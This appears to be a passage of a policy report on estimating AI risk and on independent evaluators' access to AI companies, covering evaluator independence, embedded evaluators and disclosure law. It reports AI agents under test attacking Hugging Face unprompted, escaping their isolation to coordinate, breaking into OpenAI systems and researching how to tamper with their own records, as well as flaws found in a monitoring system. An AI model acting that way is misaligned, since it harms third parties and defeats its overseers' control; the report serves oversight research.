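For cyber risk, Anterola and colleagues had enough evidence to attempt a provisional minimum. They used an estimate that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year, with a 90 per cent interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. They also had results from published tests of AI agents on a simulated 32-step attack. But they chose many other values themselves for illustration, including how attacks divide into types and how much restricted access reduces harm. They wanted later versions to replace these values with incident data, structured expert estimates and audited measurements of safeguards.

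For biological risk, they concluded that the evidence was too limited to support any numerical estimate. Cybercrime happens every day, so surveys can count victims and losses, but deliberate biological attacks are rare and there is no comparable record of attempts or success rates. The method could only identify which evidence was missing. For AI that automates AI research, they proposed measuring the usual pace of progress and checking whether a new model breaks the trend.

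Even with a good estimate of expected harm, governments would still have to decide how much harm is tolerable. California and New York law offer a reference point. They define a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage. But California's figure applies to a single incident, while the formula produces a yearly total.

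### What outsiders can see

Only some of the inputs are public. The table sorts those for cyber risk.

| Input | Public | Held by the company | Needs expert judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts | Victim surveys and police reports | Logs of misuse it detected | How many more attempts a model would prompt |
| Chance of success | Tests of released models | Tests of unreleased models | How well test results predict real attacks |
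| Harm per success | Published costs of past attacks | Records of its own incidents | The cost of attacks without precedent |
| Exposure | Terms of release | How often safeguards fail | How fast attackers would find a way round them |

Anterola and colleagues' evidence was strongest on the total cost of cybercrime and weakest on how much release conditions reduce harm. AI companies probably hold much of the missing evidence on release conditions, because they can see how often their safeguards fail.

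Getting well-calibrated estimates from experts is a separate difficulty, which Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) noted in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, drawing on a workshop with 22 specialists. They also argued that the technical questions cannot be cleanly separated from who builds and checks the risk models.

The experts are sometimes the company's own staff. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that its model Opus 4.6 could not easily do the jobs of the company's entry-level researchers, so the risk of the model automating research was very low. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, the company based this finding mainly on a survey of 16 employees, because the model was already near the maximum score on most of the relevant tests. An outsider can check what the employees answered, but not whether they were right. A panel could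 learn more by asking them for examples of work the model had completed or failed at, and inspecting that work.

### Evaluators without financial ties

In June, Anthropic (2026) proposed that US law require the largest developers to show such evidence to an independent evaluator with no financial interest in the developer. The evaluator would question the company, see its unredacted risk report and use its most capable models. It would then publish a review stating whether it disagreed with the company's main conclusions and whether the redactions in the public version were appropriate. Evaluators would have to protect confidential information but could otherwise publish freely, including any concerns about the company's conduct during the review.

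The developer would still write the first assessment, and a government agency could act on the results. As in drug appraisal in England, different people would supply the evidence, criticise it and make the decision.

Anthropic acknowledged that companies might look for the most lenient evaluator, which it called "evaluator shopping". Suppose each of five evaluators has a 20 per cent chance of missing a particular danger, independently of the others. If the government assigns one at random, the chance that the danger goes unnoticed is 20 per cent. If the company can consult all five privately and publish only the review it likes best, the chance rises to 67 per cent. Anthropic suggested that government agencies rate evaluators and randomly assign highly rated ones, particularly when the stakes are high. This would require a good supply of evaluators, and Anthropic acknowledged that a mature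 system does not yet exist.

Evaluators also need money, and Anthropic suggested government funding or a common industry fund so that no evaluator would depend on a single developer. It also raised the possibility of a waiting period before an evaluator's staff could take jobs at AI companies. METR relies mostly on donations. It does not accept payment from companies for its independent assessments, but it does accept free use of their models.

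Commercial evaluators' ties can be less visible. Faculty, which Anthropic named in September as its first embedded evaluator, belongs to the consulting firm Accenture. In December 2025, Accenture and Anthropic announced a multi-year partnership to help businesses use Claude. Faculty may still do careful work, but a rule that covered only the evaluator's own shares in the developer would not apply to this tie.

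### Access by invitation

Congress had not acted on the proposal by September, when Amodei (2026) committed Anthropic in *We Must Pace the Frontier* to giving outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access". The evaluators would check whether the company followed its own safety practices, report incidents, and examine both its finished models and how it trained them. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company would adopt the approach too, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*.

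An evaluator inside a company can find out what evidence exists. A panel needs to know this before it can infer anything from the company's silence. Even a published list of the tests the company had run, without the results, would help the panel notice what was missing.

METR had already shown that several companies would share private evidence for one assessment. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR their most capable internal models and extensive non-public information for its Frontier Risk Report in May 2026. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR documented 44 incidents in which AI agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions. A common threshold would require comparing companies in this way.

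Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks. Those supervisors work for a regulator with legal powers, and a bank can't remove them for asking questions it dislikes. AI evaluators, however, are there at the company's invitation. Anthropic has admitted that the parallel is imperfect, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*.

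On 29 September President Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It commits each company to internal safety controls, an internal team that checks them, an outside auditor or evaluator, and oversight by an independent board committee. IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign 'super intelligence' accord* quotes a passage saying it may make sense to turn these steps into law over time. They are voluntary for now (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*), though Trump called the accord "morally binding".

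The accord does not choose a common auditor or a single testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. Two companies could therefore keep their promise and still produce results that nobody can compare. Each company's outside auditor reports to a committee of that company's board, which may help the company fix problems but doesn't ensure that a shared panel learns about them.

In September, evaluators published a letter asking, at a minimum, for broad access, independent control of their findings and protection from retaliation. More than 200 researchers have signed it.

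### Who decides what evaluators publish

Amodei had said that evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI had promised them "editorial independence". In October, Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had nevertheless sought significant control over what evaluators could publish. Two people familiar with the talks said the companies were still asking for strict editorial control on 5 October. One of them said Anthropic's position appeared to have changed by 8 October.

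Anthropic replied that this description did not fit all of its discussions. It said evaluators it had worked with before would control their methods, conclusions and publications, but that it reserved the right to comment on and approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI said it did not seek approval rights over the full text of reports, and that its standard practice was to redact confidential information and let evaluators disclose whether it had made major redactions.

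The companies have a legitimate worry that an evaluator who learns how one of them trains its models could reveal the method to a rival, even by accident. The talks covered having company staff watch evaluators at work and barring an evaluator embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. But information that is valuable to a competitor may also be relevant to the danger. For example, if a company changes its training method and the model starts hiding its mistakes, an evaluator can hardly explain the problem without mentioning the method.

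Using separate evaluators for each company also limits how many companies an organisation can assess. One with 20 qualified people could staff separate teams of six for only three companies. If the teams can't exchange notes, nobody can tell whether one company's test is stricter than another's.

On 15 October Anthropic announced more generous terms for METR. Reuters' *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that six METR employees now have office space and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Anthropic can't veto their findings but can require redactions in narrowly defined categories, and METR can publicly question the redactions without revealing what they conceal. METR's other staff have no access to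 the team's work, even if they work with Anthropic on something else.

METR has the highest of three levels of access. Evaluators at the middle level receive less information but have similar publication rights. Those at the lowest level carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is at the lowest level and is reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic said it would consider giving SecureBio more access and freedom after the review.

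A company can reasonably want to test a new reviewer's discretion before showing it everything. But the arrangement also gives the reviewer a reason to soften its criticism, since the company it is reviewing will decide whether to promote it. Letting an outside body decide would reduce that pressure without exposing any more secrets.

### Six days at OpenAI

METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety non-profit, had already investigated a serious incident under terms set by a company. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity tasks attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without being told to. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another found a way to communicate. Roughly 700 of them joined the attack.

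OpenAI invited three researchers to its offices for two days at the end of July, then let them return twice in August to fill gaps they had pointed out, for a total of six days. On the first two visits they had about 285 transcripts of agents' work, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. On the third, OpenAI supplied nearly 1,200 from a broader search, some of which were also in the first set. Without that visit, the researchers would have had little more than a fifth of the roughly 1,300 transcripts they eventually reviewed. One of the researchers, Ajeya Cotra, said they learned about the complex way the agents had organised themselves only on the last day, according to The Indian Express' *After OpenAI's bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*, a republished New York Times article.

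The researchers could check part of what OpenAI gave them. They took a random sample of 100 messages between agents and looked for the transcript in which an agent had written each one. They concluded that the agents in their data wrote well over 95 per cent of the relevant messages on the main message board. The check depended on having two sets of records to compare, so an evaluator who receives only one file from a company can't do it.

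The researchers also depended on OpenAI for tools. The transcripts were far too long to read in the time available, so they had AI agents analyse them, using about $400,000 of free credits from OpenAI. The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack. It made mistakes and often adopted the point of view of the agents it was reading about. The researchers did not catch it lying, but they were not confident they would have noticed.

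OpenAI also decided what the researchers could examine. It excluded the agents' later break-in to some of OpenAI's own systems, the quality of the company's safeguards and its plans to improve them. Buck Shlegeris, the head of Redwood, thought the break-in at OpenAI probably mattered more than the attack on Hugging Face for judging how serious the incident was. OpenAI said the collaboration set an important precedent and that it would use the experience to better support future investigations.

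OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published report. The researchers' private version quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' reasoning. OpenAI allowed 30 quotations in the public version, so the researchers paraphrased others. They stated that OpenAI had redacted nothing else important to their conclusions, except where noted in the report.

In a footnote, they admitted worrying that a harsh experience might discourage AI developers from inviting outsiders to investigate the next serious incident. This worry also influenced their decisions about drafting, editing and redactions. They still stood by their substantive conclusions.

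The usual conflict-of-interest rules would probably not have caught this. METR took no payment, and nothing suggests that its researchers owned shares in OpenAI. But METR needs access to do its work, and the company it was investigating could refuse it in future. The admission doesn't show that the report was wrong, and METR published many facts that embarrassed OpenAI. But excluding financial ties isn't enough to make an evaluator independent when companies can choose whom to let in.

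Another review at OpenAI produced less public information. Between 21 July and 11 August, METR and Redwood each sent a researcher to examine the system OpenAI uses to monitor its AI agents. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that the evaluators found several weaknesses and gave the company a 61-page report. OpenAI said it had fixed all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, though the evaluators had not verified this. The public received only a broad summary. Under the agreement, OpenAI could redact sensitive information, and the evaluators could not independently disclose that it had done so. A panel setting a common threshold would want the measurements in the 61-page report.

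Employees could give outsiders evidence directly, but they risk losing their jobs. In April 2024 The Information reported that OpenAI had dismissed two researchers for allegedly leaking information. One of them, Leopold Aschenbrenner, later said the supposed leak was a planning document on safety that he had shared with three outside researchers for comment after removing sensitive details. He also said his memo to the board about weak security was a major reason for his dismissal. OpenAI said that raising security concerns had not led to his dismissal, and it disputed many of his claims about its work. Outsiders can't easily tell which account is right, but either way, other employees may have become more cautious.

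### What a legal duty to disclose would recover

US federal law does not yet require AI companies to hand over this evidence. In June 2026 Trump signed an order under which developers may voluntarily give the government access to their most powerful models for up to 30 days before release (AFP, *Trump signs AI order giving government access to powerful models*, 2026). In November, Anthropic's chief executive called for legislation on testing, auditing and embedded evaluators (Amodei, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, 2026).

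Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* explains that California and New York require frontier developers to test their models and to publish summaries of the results and an account of how they evaluate catastrophic risks. California's law, SB 53, also requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days, and protects certain employees who report serious dangers. Anthropic's proposal would add regular risk reports and independent evaluators.

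A reporting duty provides information only about incidents that fit its definition. Anthropic proposed a federal version with the same 15-day limit. Its definition of an incident includes theft of a model's weights, loss of control that causes death or injury, and a model's use of deception to evade its developer's monitoring, if that materially increases catastrophic risk. It is unclear whether the attack on Hugging Face would count. Nobody was hurt. The agents did research ways to tamper with their own records, but lawyers could dispute whether that materially increased catastrophic risk. A duty to report near misses would be more useful to a panel, which needs to know how often controls fail as well as how often people die.

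The EU has the strongest powers. Its AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess serious risks and report serious incidents. The European Commission can demand documents, test models and fine a company that gives it false information. But the requirements barely specify how to measure these risks. According to Jackson and colleagues, the code of practice calls for "state of the art" risk modelling without defining the term, and experts disagree on what it means. Two developers could therefore comply using different calculations, which a panel would have to reconcile. EU officials must also keep trade secrets confidential, so a UN panel or a government outside the EU can't simply ask the Commission for the files.

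The table compares what a panel without company members could expect to learn under each arrangement.

| Information | If access is voluntary | If the law requires disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| Tests of unreleased models | What the company agrees to show | Most of it, if the law covers models the company uses internally |
| Unfavourable or abandoned tests | Little, unless an evaluator discovers them | Most of it, if companies must register tests in advance |
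| Incident records | Only the incidents and dates the company allows | Most of it, if the definition includes near misses |
| Failure rates of safeguards | Often only a public summary | Detailed figures, at least in confidence |
| Employees' practical judgement | Whatever staff choose to explain | Answers to specific questions, but not everything they know |

Excluding companies does more harm while access to their evidence is voluntary, because a company that resents losing its seat can also stop sharing its data. A legal duty to share would remove that threat for the first four kinds of information. Giving company employees a vote would be a poor substitute for that duty, because they may need their employer's permission to share what they know.

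Registering tests would be harder for AI than for pesticides, because developers constantly run and change their tests. The law could require registration only for the tests a company uses to decide whether a model has reached a danger threshold. The company would record each test and its pass mark before seeing the result, and the panel would receive every result, including those from tests the company later judged faulty.

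A disclosure law would recover employees' judgement least well. The researchers spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI employees, partly to understand how the company had compiled the data it provided. A law could require companies to make such employees available for private interviews, but it could not make them volunteer a problem that nobody had thought to ask about.
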